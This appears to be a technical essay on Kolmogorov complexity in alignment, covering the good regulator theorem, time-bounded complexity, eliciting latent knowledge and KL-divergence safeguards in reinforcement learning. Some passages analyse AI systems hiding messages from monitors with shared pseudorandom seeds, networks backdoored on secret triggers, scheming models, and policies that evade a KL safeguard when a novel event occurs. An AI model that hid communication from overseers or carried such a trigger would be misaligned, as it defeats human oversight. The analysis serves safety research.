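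If this were true in a strong sense, every capable AI system would contain a world model. Developers could look for the model, read what the system expects to happen, and compare that with what the system tells them. Alignment researchers call results of this kind selection theorems, because they let researchers infer an agent's internal structure from its success. The explainer *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* recommends the 1970 result to readers interested in such theorems, but notes that people dispute whether the paper proves the claim in its title.

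### A mapping from states to actions

In Conant and Ashby's setting, the state of the system and the action of the regulator together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Their theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

To see why, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could then lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common, so it was not optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

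"Model" here means only that the action depends on the state in a fixed way. As the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a regulator that just copies the state would count, and the proof assumes the regulator is given the state directly, so it has nothing to work out. A constant action also counts, such as a wedge that keeps a door open in every wind but contains no information about the wind. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, although they call these "unnecessarily complex". Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main theorem "correct but trivial".

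Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a regulator that keeps a house at exactly −10°C scores perfectly on it. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) recovers a version of the claim by showing that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as if it had a model. But because this interpretation fits every successful regulator, an engineer cannot learn from it what to look for inside one.

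### World and regulator as programs

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces the mapping with shared information. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange symbols for N steps, during which the world produces an N-bit output x. In a comparison run, the regulator is off and emits only zeros, and the world produces y. With N taken as known, a = K(x) and b = K(y) are the complexities of the two outputs. The gap Δ = b − a measures how much simpler the regulator makes the output, and R is a good regulator if Δ is positive. R contains a model of W if their algorithmic mutual information, M(W:R), is positive, up to logarithmic slack.

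Suppose an observer starts with a simplicity prior over pairs of programs, sees x, and knows b. The theorem states that for some constant C, every pair that produces these runs satisfies

P(W,R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ).

The proof has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the pair is its prior weight divided by the total weight of all programs that print x. That total is at least 2^-K(x), so the probability is at most 2^(a − K(W,R)).
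2. Since M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R), the exponent equals a − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R).
3. A short piece of code can run W with a silent regulator and print y. If this code takes c bits, then K(W) is at least b − c.
4. Substituting this gives an exponent of at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R) + c. Ruffini drops K(R), which only weakens the bound, and absorbs c into C.

The constant C also covers the coding theorem and the code that joins the two programs, but the upper bound hardly depends on either, because the total in the first step is at least 2^-K(x), with no constant factor, and the joining code only makes the pair less probable. The remaining part of C is c. Tromp's universal lambda machine takes 232 bits in its own code, so 250 bits is a reasonable guess for c on that machine. The logarithmic slack comes from interpreting M as K(W) − K(W|R), the number of bits that the regulator saves in describing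 the world.

### A week with a thermostat

Suppose a thermometer records a house's temperature every minute for a week, giving 10,080 readings. With the heating off, the readings follow the weather and contain about one unpredictable bit each, so b, the compressed length of the record, is about 10,000 bits. With the thermostat on, nearly all readings are close to 20°C and the record compresses to 500 bits, so the gap is about 9,500 bits. The thermostat turns the heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and we can suppose its program is 150 bits long.

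Two programs can't share more information than the shorter one contains, up to a constant, so M is at most about 150. The theorem then gives the actual house and thermostat a probability of at most C × 2^-9,350. This bound is correct, but it has nothing to do with whether the thermostat has a model. Ruffini's world is deterministic, so its program has to include the week's weather, which is one of about 2^10,000 possibilities.

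Ruffini holds that even a simple on/off thermostat has a very compressed model of its world, since its program reflects that heating raises the temperature and that the target rarely changes. The two thresholds take about seven bits each, and the direction of the heater's effect takes one. If the world's program also contains all of this, the two programs share about 15 bits. The error term, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, is about 13 bits even before adding any constants, so it is about as large as the thermostat's entire model.

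The gap is also hard to measure. Ruffini suggests estimating a and b with an ordinary compressor, but a compressor gives only upper bounds, and the third step of the proof needs a lower bound on K(y). If a 200-bit pseudorandom generator drives the weather, and the rest of the world's program is short, gzip may still need 10,000 bits to encode the record. The measured gap would then be 9,500 bits, while the true gap could be no more than a few hundred.

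### From one pair to all pairs

The theorem limits the probability of each pair separately. Ruffini then states a much stronger consequence, that the total probability of all pairs with M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k is at most a constant times 2^-k. For the thermostat, k = 20 would make it nearly certain that M is at least 9,480 bits, more than sixty times the length of the thermostat's program.

This consequence does not follow, because there may be very many improbable pairs. Each extra bit of shared information doubles the weight of a pair but roughly halves the number of such pairs. The paper's appendix has the same gap where it argues that programs for x that are k bits longer than necessary have a combined probability of about 2^-k. The argument allows for about 2^k of these programs, each with 2^-k times the weight of the shortest, so it shows only that their combined probability is at most a constant.

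A world with a mute button is a counterexample to Ruffini's consequence. Suppose the world contains a random string z of a million bits. It prints zeros if the regulator presses mute and z otherwise, and the regulator always presses mute. The gap is about a million bits, but the regulator's program is tiny and shares almost no information with z. There are 2^1,000,000 such worlds, one for each z, and each has a weight of about 2^-1,000,000 times a constant for the fixed code. If the fixed code takes 300 bits, these worlds together have about 2^-300 of the probability, however long z is. By Ruffini's consequence, their share should be only about 2^-1,000,000 when z has a million bits.

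In the appendix, Ruffini describes a similar world that prints zeros if the regulator's output begins with a long enough run of zeros, and prints a random string otherwise. He uses it to show that a simple output in a single run does not prove that M is positive. (A switched-off regulator also emits zeros, so this world has no gap between the two runs, but changing the signal to ones creates a gap.) He regards such accidents as rare, and proves this for worlds that scramble the regulator's output reversibly. The mute button is not reversible, because every regulator that presses mute produces the same zeros, so nobody can identify the regulator from the world and its output.

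For reversible worlds there is a sound result. If a fixed program can recover R from W and x, then

M(W:R) ≥ K(R) − K(x) − O(log n),

where n is the length of the programs. Suppose the world adds a million bits of fixed random noise to whatever the regulator emits, and the regulator cancels the noise exactly without hearing it first. Its program must then contain the noise, and the two programs share about a million bits. No plausible error term threatens that conclusion. But this regulator contains a recording, whereas a thermostat gets by with a sensor and two thresholds.

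### What fifty shared bits could be

The sign of M can depend on the programming language. By Tromp's figures, moving from the lambda language to combinatory logic can shorten a program by up to 130 bits or lengthen it by up to 617. M is the sum of two complexities minus a third, so it can fall by as much as 130 + 130 + 617 = 877 bits. A positive M in the lambda language is guaranteed to stay positive in combinatory logic only if it exceeds 877 bits.

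For the theorem to give a particular pair with M ≤ 877 a probability below one in a million, the gap Δ has to exceed 877 + 20 + 250, or about 1,150 bits. That is only 144 bytes, which a week of temperatures easily provides. But the calculation applies only to one pair chosen in advance. The mute button shows that no gap is large enough by itself to conclude that whatever regulator is at work probably shares more than 877 bits with its world. The regulator's own program would also have to be at least about 877 bits long.

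Suppose somebody nevertheless showed that M exceeded all the slack by 50 bits. Knowing the regulator's program would shorten the description of the world by at least 50 bits. Those bits could encode seven temperature thresholds, which would be a small but useful model, but they could equally be a 50-bit serial number that the manufacturer stored in both the thermostat and the boiler. M does not depend on whether the regulator ever uses the shared bits or where in its program they are. The shared bits may be spread across the whole program, and recovering them may take longer than anyone could wait.

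Ruffini says explicitly that positive mutual information does not imply a working replica of the world inside the regulator. He contrasts this with the internal model principle of control theory, which makes a structural claim under stricter assumptions. To cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly, a controller for a linear system must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For a constant disturbance, this copy is an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors, and an engineer can point to it in the circuit. An on/off thermostat has no integrator, and the temperature cycles around the target instead of settling on it.

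Ruffini also derives an objective and a planner. The coding theorem implies that a regulator with a large gap behaves as if its objective were to minimize K(x), and the regulator counts as a planner because any deterministic program defines a policy. Ruffini calls the objective a representation rather than a mechanism and the planner tautological, so neither gives an inspector anything to find inside the regulator. The journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), presents his theorem as a diagnostic and adds that one must first decide where the regulator ends and the world begins.

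### Remembering enough for any game

Wentworth's repair uses ordinary probabilities, with no constants or logarithms. The regulator first receives data X about a system S and stores a summary M (here a memory, not mutual information). It then receives a second input Y, which determines the decision it faces, and chooses an action using only M and Y. For example, X might be a morning's satellite images, S the afternoon's weather, and Y a question from a farmer, a pilot or a bookmaker.

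Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximizes expected utility exactly and stores as little information as possible. He also assumes that whenever two values of X lead to different probabilities for S, at least one Y has a different best action in the two cases. The regulator then has to store different summaries for those values. If two values of X lead to the same probabilities, the best actions are the same, so storing the difference would waste memory. The summary M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the Bayesian probabilities for S given X.

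This is much closer to what people mean by a model than a positive M(W:R) is. The door wedge doesn't qualify, because it faces only one decision. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the original theorem to noisy outcomes and imperfect knowledge. But Wentworth's result doesn't guarantee that the model is readable, because a one-to-one correspondence allows any encoding, including an encrypted one.

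The repaired theorem also replaces the error terms with exact conditions, which real systems meet only roughly. Suppose one set of images implies a 50% chance of rain and another 51%. A bet that costs 50.5 cents and pays a dollar if it rains is worth taking only in the second case. An agent that ignores the difference loses an average of half a cent in one of the two cases, so it is nearly optimal even though its memory does not contain the full probabilities. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses this by proving quantitative versions, in which low average regret forces an agent's memory to keep two situations apart if enough of its tasks depend on the difference by a large margin.

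Other results recover the model from behavior. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that querying a nearly optimal, general agent as a black box is enough to approximately reconstruct its environment. The proof covers agents that act randomly and see only part of their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains that earlier results of this kind rely on giving the agent an explicit label for each task and recover the world model by changing the label. Without labels, the agent has to infer its situation from experience, so its memory must contain that information. These results require success across many tasks, whereas Ruffini's theorem starts from a single run. They also yield a usable model, but they do not show where in the network it is.

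## What the identities say when computation is limited

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so an equality between complexities can hold even if no real observer can use it. Some of these equalities fail when the complexity measure takes running time into account.

### Two facts that nobody can use

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips with more than negligible success. Suppose one stretches a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. A compact generator needs less than 10,000 bits of code, so the seed and the code describe the string in about a hundred-thousandth of its length. But an observer who sees only the string can't compress it noticeably. Searching for the seed by trying all 2^256 possibilities would take about 10^41 times the age of the universe at 10^18 tries per second.

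Anyone can hide a message with such a string by flipping the message's bits wherever the string has a one. Two AI systems that shared a seed could exchange messages this way, and the messages would look like noise to a monitor. It doesn't help the monitor that an encrypted message has at most about 10,000 bits more Kolmogorov complexity than the original.

The same thing happens when N is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes. A short program can find the factors of N by trying every possible divisor, so K(factors | N) is O(1), perhaps a few hundred bits in a small language. There are about 2^2026 such pairs of primes, so N contains about 2,026 bits of information about its factors, which is enough to identify them. But trial division takes up to 2^1024 steps. Much faster methods exist, but no published method is practical for numbers this large on an ordinary computer. Finding a practical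 method would not change K(factors | N), which does not depend on running time.

### Putting running time into the definition

Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) is the smallest value of |Π| + log t (rounded up) over all programs Π and times t such that Π prints x within t steps.

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit. The running time of trial division on N can add as many as 1,024 bits, so by this measure trial division is no better than writing out the smaller factor. Changing the universal machine still adds the length of an interpreter, and it also adds the logarithm of the interpreter's slowdown. For example, an interpreter that runs everything a thousand times more slowly adds about ten bits on top of its length.

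A second measure, K^t with a raised t, sets a hard limit on running time. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a polynomial such as n². The randomized version of Levin's measure, rKt, allows programs that flip coins if they print x within t steps with probability at least 2/3.

A speed prior is a simplicity prior that also penalizes slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002. In the simplest version, a program of l bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^-l / t. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, it penalizes programs for the computation needed to simulate whole universes, but only mildly. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the visible universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations. A program that carried out all of them would lose 399 bits, fewer than the 747 needed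 to guarantee a ranking in both of Tromp's languages. A schemer that used 10% more computation than an honest model would lose only log 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, compared with the seven bits it saved in Carlsmith's numbered database.

The pseudorandom string is not random by any of these measures. Its generator is fast, and even 10^11 steps add only 37 bits to Kt. The observer can't tell the string from a random one because finding the short program takes too long, and these measures include only the time needed to run it.

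### Easy in one direction

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to undo. An efficient program can compute f(x) from x, but no efficient program given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces f(x). Multiplying primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography relies on them.

One-way functions would break the symmetry of information for observers with limited time. Let x be 256 random bits and let y = f(x), where the program for f is known and f never gives two inputs the same output. Without a time limit, x and y determine each other, and the chain rule holds in both orders. Suppose instead that programs can run for only 2^50 steps. Describing x takes about 256 bits, and y then needs almost no more, so the pair takes about 256 bits. Describing y first also takes about 256 bits, but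 x then needs a program that inverts f at this value. If that program had L bits, anyone could find x by running all 2^L candidates for 2^50 steps each and checking the results with f, which would take about 2^(L+50) steps. So if inverting f takes about 2^256 steps, L is at least about 206. Describing the pair in this order therefore takes at least about 462 bits instead of 256. The chain rule's usual error is on the order of the logarithm of the length, which is 8 here, and the error of 206 bits is far larger.

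The easy half of the chain rule still holds under a time limit, because running two programs in succession takes only the sum of their running times. The proof of the hard half fails, because it runs all programs in parallel and waits for them without a time limit. Hu, Manor and Oliveira (2026) recount in *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* that Kolmogorov speculated this theorem might be a good place to show that some tasks require exhaustive search.

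That question is closely related to whether P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Work from the 1990s showed that symmetry of information holds for K^t if P = NP and fails if one-way functions exist. P and NP may still differ without one-way functions existing, for example because hard problems are too rare to generate on purpose.

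Later results tightened the connection. For a variant of K^t in which every program can read the same random string, one-way functions exist exactly when the symmetry fails on average for pairs of strings that an efficient program can generate. Liu and Pass also proved a theorem, which *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates, that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient program gets K^t wrong on a noticeable share of random strings.

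### A failure that needs no assumption

Researchers have settled whether symmetry of information holds for Kt and rKt, which allow exponentially long computations, without assuming anything about P and NP. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that it fails for Kt. His proof builds a string of high complexity by brute force, a method that doesn't carry over to rKt because a randomized search may produce a different string each time.

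Hu and colleagues took another route. They assume that the symmetry holds for rKt with an error of at most some power of log n, and derive a contradiction:

1. Under this assumption, a nearly shortest program for x has a very short description given x. One can therefore make a manageable list of candidate programs.
2. Every x also has a nearly optimal program that runs fairly fast. To show this, they split x into halves, prove that one half must have a fast description, and repeat the argument on the other half, at most log n times.
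3. Running the candidates and checking which of them print x then gives a good estimate of rKt(x), in a time only moderately longer than polynomial.
4. Igor Oliveira had proved in 2019 that no randomized algorithm can estimate rKt so quickly.

For every constant c, there are infinitely many lengths n at which some pair of n-bit strings violates the symmetry by more than (log n)^c bits. For strings of a billion bits and c = 3, this bound is about 27,000 bits, compared with a logarithmic slack of about 30. But the theorem is also asymptotic, so a billion may not be one of these lengths, and it concerns only the worst pair of strings. It also leaves open whether the symmetry holds with a larger error, such as the square root of n.

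The failure is much larger if x and y come with a third string w that everyone can read and that may be far longer than either. Hu and colleagues prove that the error can then be a fixed fraction of n. Someone who studies a network with access to all its weights is in a similar position.

*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that may guess. Such a program describes x if at least one sequence of guesses produces x and every other sequence produces x or an error message. For a randomized version, symmetry of information holds on average for strings that an efficient program can generate. It probably fails in the worst case, because otherwise several complexity classes that most researchers consider different would be the same.

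| Measure | What it counts | Symmetry of information |
|---|---|---|
| K | Program length | Holds up to O(log n) |
| Kt | Length plus logarithm of running time | Fails |
| rKt | The same, for programs that flip coins | Fails by more than any fixed power of log n |
| K^t | Length, within a polynomial time limit | Holds if P = NP, fails if one-way functions exist |
| nKt | Length plus logarithm of running time, for programs that guess | Fails unless some complexity classes coincide |

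### The assumptions after autumn 2026

AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 3, 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that P and NP surely differ but that nobody has a good approach to proving it. One reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months.

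The closest result is a proof that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, differ. It concerns the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix. Anthropic and OpenAI independently proved that computing the permanent with additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many operations. Anthropic's bound is the stronger, at 2 to the power of a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't settle P versus NP, because algebraic operations could be much weaker than those of an ordinary computer, and the proof contains no technique for handling ordinary computation.

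The exponential time hypothesis, which was generally expected to be true, stated that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three of n yes-or-no variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a paper from OpenAI both refute it. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed within a month. The new running times are still longer than any polynomial, so they are compatible with P ≠ NP and with the existence of one-way functions.

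They also have no effect on any problem that fits into a computer. Szeider calculated from the parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search whenever the problem has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The visible universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

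On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, so it is unclear whether multiplying primes still looks like a one-way function. They said the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), Anthropic's models had also found a theoretical attack on other problems used in encryption. Such attacks rule out particular candidates for one-way functions but don't show that no one-way function exists.

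Resolving P versus NP would not be enough to support an argument about a particular AI system. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing methods solve every problem people care about. Polynomial time is also an asymptotic idea, so replacing K with K^t leaves an unknown number of steps in place of an unknown number of bits.

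### Whether a model can learn from its own games

The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in board games by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites it against the claim that a model learns nothing new from self-play or from synthetic data generated by another program. That claim seems to follow from the fact that a computation can raise the complexity of its input by at most the length of its own code, up to a constant.

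Suppose the rules of the game, AlphaZero's training code and the random seed fit into a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and the trained network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each, or 800 million bits. The weights then have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 8 million bits. Given the code and the seed, their complexity is O(1), because one can run the training to produce them. In this sense the network learned nothing. But the training run added computation, and without it nobody can play like AlphaZero just from reading the code.

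Finzi and colleagues therefore define a measure for observers with limited time. Let X be a random dataset and T a time limit. Among all programs P that can generate datasets and calculate their probabilities within the time T, choose the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log 1/P(X).

The length of this program is the epiplexity of X, and the second term is X's time-bounded entropy. The split into structure and noise is the same as in sophistication, but the time limit prevents the program from doing an enormous calculation, such as working out the probability of every state of the coffee automaton.

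For n coin flips, the best program assigns every string equal probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the entropy is n. The output of a pseudorandom generator gives almost the same result. Its time-bounded entropy is at least n − 2 − nε and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the small advantage with which an efficient program can tell the output from coin flips. K^t doesn't reflect this high entropy because it allows a different program for each output, with the seed written into it. Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity require a single program for all seeds.

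Computation can increase this kind of information. A transformation may add a great deal if it is hard to undo, but it adds little if a short and fast program can reverse it. The order of the data also matters, although the total is the same in either order for K and ordinary entropy. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. Finzi and colleagues found orderings of the same data that made the training loss worse but increased the estimated epiplexity and improved performance on new tasks.

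One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. Suppose a network trains on 100 million tokens and ends with a loss of 3 bits per token. If its loss averaged 1 bit above that level over the first million tokens and then settled, the estimate is 1 million bits of structure, compared with 300 million bits of noise in a test set of 100 million tokens. A more rigorous method adds up the differences between a student network's predictions and those of a teacher network that generates its training data. Across four groups of datasets, the area method usually gave larger values, but the two methods' estimates correlated well, especially within each group.

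In experiments, simple rules such as cellular automata and the Lorenz equations, a small model of a chaotic flow, produced data with both apparent randomness and structure that a network could learn. Differences in the amount of learnable structure, called epiplexity, also help explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. Typical datasets contained orders of magnitude less of this structure than noise.

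These figures depend on the networks and training methods, and a better method might find a shorter program. The theory guarantees much less. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least like log n. For 10^12 bits, that is about 40 bits times an unknown factor, which is no larger than the slack in the classical identities. The evidence that self-play and simulation create a lot of structure therefore comes from the measurements and from AlphaZero itself. It is strong enough that a developer can't assume a model's own output contains nothing new and is therefore harmless to train on. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't show that the structure is useful for any particular task.

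### Reading a fact out of the weights

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The developers watch the vault through a camera, but a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The system's internal state may encode that the diamond is gone, even though the camera image looks normal. The developers want a second program, a reporter, that reads this state and answers truthfully.

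A low value of K(answer | weights, inputs) is informative only for a long list of answers. A single yes-or-no answer has complexity O(1) given anything at all, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. So even if a system's weights and inputs determine the answer, its low complexity doesn't support the claim that somebody can read it out. But if a million unpredictable answers have a complexity of 1,000 bits given the weights and inputs, then nearly all the information about them is in the weights and inputs.

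The 1,000-bit program may still have to search. Suppose somebody trains a network to misbehave only when its input contains a secret string x. The network recognizes x by checking whether f(x) equals a stored value y, where f is a one-way function that never repeats an output. The weights determine x, and K(x | weights) is O(1). But even an inspector who understands every part of the network can't find x without inverting f, and neither can the network. The string also has a short description if the program is allowed to guess x and then check it. Goldberg and colleagues note that such a description gives no evident way to find the right guess.

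A more careful argument is limited to facts that the network computes and uses, which excludes hidden strings like x. A fast program for the answers then exists, because one can run the network and read the relevant activations. The remaining difficulty is finding the right reporter, the program that reads the activations, among all the programs of similar length. The developers can test a reporter only on questions to which they know the answer. On those questions, a reporter that states what a human would conclude from the camera gives the same answers as one that states what the system has worked out. The two differ only when the camera is wrong and nobody can tell. Which one the developers get depends on the training process's prior, and possibly on a margin of a few bits that nobody has calculated.

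Another shortcut uses the symmetry of information. Suppose that knowing the true state of the vault shortens the description of the network's activations by 10,000 bits. The classical identity then implies that knowing the activations shortens the description of the true state by 10,000 bits, to within the slack. An inspector with limited time can't rely on this step. The violations that Hu and colleagues proved are worst cases, and a trained network may well come closer to satisfying the identity, but an argument that uses this step would need evidence that it does.

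### Limits that hold for every observer

A time limit only removes programs from consideration, so K^t(x) and Kt(x) are never smaller than K(x). Every lower bound on K therefore also applies to observers with limited time. For instance, no efficient compressor can noticeably shorten most strings. Similarly, the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is never less than the ordinary entropy of the data, and more computing time can only lower that sum.

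We can conclude little about what anyone can do from the fact that a short program exists, unless the program is also fast and somebody can find it. The inference from weights to readable facts fails for this reason, and so does the inference about self-play, which treats the weights as already present in the code.

The bound on new information still rules some things out when computation is limited. If a random 256-bit password had no influence on a network's training, no amount of self-play will reveal it. More generally, running a program f on some data can raise the information that the data share with an outside string by at most about K(f) bits. A system trained only by self-play may find strategies that no human has thought of, but it can't learn more about what its users want than the rules and the code already contain.

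More computing power also can't help an auditor prove that a network's weights have no short description. Chaitin proved that any fixed system of axioms has a limit L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Finzi and colleagues put L at a few thousand bits on typical machines, whereas the weights of the largest models take up terabytes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result for an observer who treats all planner-reward pairs as equally likely also holds when computation is limited, because more calculation would not help. Their result for a simplicity prior carries over less directly, because no real observer can use a prior based on K, and whatever prior they use instead may rank the explanations differently.

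## The divergence penalty in reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model. The model produces responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward rarely matches exactly what the developers want, so a model that optimizes it too well may do things they would not approve of. To guard against this, developers commonly penalize the model for drifting from a trusted base model, usually one that learned to imitate human writing.

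Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this safeguard can fail if the base model is an ideal imitator with a simplicity prior. Their theorem includes an unknown constant in an upper limit on divergence from the base model. The constant doesn't have to be negligible for the argument to work, as long as the total divergence stays within what the developers allow.

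### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

where the sum covers all possible actions a. It is the average amount of evidence per action that an observer would gain that π, not β, is acting. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a base model that plays a teacher stays silent 1% of the time and answers 99% of the time. A new policy that stays silent half the time has a divergence of

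0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the base model is silent 1% of the time, a policy that is always silent has a KL divergence from it of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. If the base model were never silent, any chance of silence in the new policy would make the divergence infinite. This is why KL divergence is attractive as a safeguard. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, would let the new policy take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the base model never took it.

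In training, developers usually subtract a multiple of log(π/β) from the reward, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for reasoning models. A larger multiple leaves the model a smaller KL budget.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as optimization increases a language model's KL divergence from its starting point. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from the large one rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They also warned that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior with little KL divergence.

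### A theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that alternates between actions and observations over one long life. Trusted humans choose the first k actions. The base policy ξ is Solomonoff's mixture of all computable predictors. It has learned from those actions and predicts what the humans would do next.

Even a very good imitator is an imperfect substitute for the humans it imitates. Solomonoff's error bound keeps KL(human‖imitator) small, but safety requires KL(new policy‖human) to be small. Suppose the humans never delete a certain file, the imitator deletes it with probability 0.001, and the new policy copies the imitator. The new policy's divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the humans' divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats, but the new policy's divergence from the humans is infinite.

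The theorem concerns an event E that happens for the first time, such as the first email to a particular office. Let U be the agent's utility function, for example the sum of its rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let h be the history so far, and let v be any value below the best expected utility available from that point on, according to ξ. Then some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

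KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits.

The paper divides the right-hand side by log 2, which changes nothing if the logarithm is base 2. Its proof supports the bound as written here, in bits, and multiplying by 0.693 converts it to nats.

- K(U) is the length of a program for the utility function, including the number of steps it covers. Adding up rewards takes little code.
- K(E) is the length of a program that recognizes the event.
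- K(v × ξ(h)) is the length of a program for the target value multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the observations so far. The search for a good policy needs this number to know when to stop.
- d is the remaining code, which performs the search, applies Bayes' rule and switches behavior when E occurs. It depends on the universal machine, but not on U, E, the history or the length of the agent's life.

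To prove the theorem, we can modify any predictor ν in the imitator's mixture to get a predictor ν′ that behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then follows a policy that earns more than v. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, where Δ is the sum of the four terms, so ν′ starts with at least 2^-Δ times the weight of ν. Because the two make identical predictions until E happens, no amount of human data before then can change their relative weights.

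Every predictor has a modified version of this kind, so when E happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the divergence is at most Δ bits in total, however long the agent then acts. While the agent waits for a suitable event, it can copy the imitator without adding any divergence, which leaves all of the permitted divergence for the switch.

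More training data helps little. It makes some events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". The simplest such T might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, but there is usually a simple one close by. For example, after a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2^40, and writing down the number 40 takes about ten bits.

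### How many bits fit into a budget

Many alignment arguments that rely on Kolmogorov complexity require one complexity to exceed another, and showing this takes a lower bound that nobody can compute. This theorem needs only upper bounds, which anyone can get by writing a program for the search or for the event and counting its bits. A program that is longer than necessary still gives a valid bound. Changing the universal machine adds at most the length of an interpreter. So on every machine, some finite budget is large enough for the reward-seeking policy, but the size of that budget depends on the machine.

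Cohen and colleagues call d small but don't estimate it. It has to include code that runs other programs, and Tromp's universal lambda machine already takes 232 bits in its own language. The term K(v × ξ(h)) is easier to bound. If the observations so far contain a trillion bits of information, their probability is roughly 2 to the power of minus a trillion. Writing down that exponent takes about 50 bits in self-delimiting form, and reaching a target within 1% of the optimum takes about seven more. This term grows with the logarithm of the agent's experience, so the bound depends slightly on the history.

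Budgets in experiments are much smaller than these numbers. Choosing the best of n responses produces a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested up to 8,192 responses. They argue that the budget should be roughly the natural logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and smaller if few of those comparisons are relevant to any one prompt. The table also includes the two budgets from Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

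| Budget | Nats | Bits | Rarest behavior it could make certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 responses | 5.9 | 8.5 | 1 in 370 |
| Best of 8,192 responses | 8.0 | 11.6 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, smaller budget | 10 | 14.4 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Logarithm of 300,000 comparisons | 12.6 | 18.2 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, larger budget | 20 | 28.9 | 1 in 485 million |

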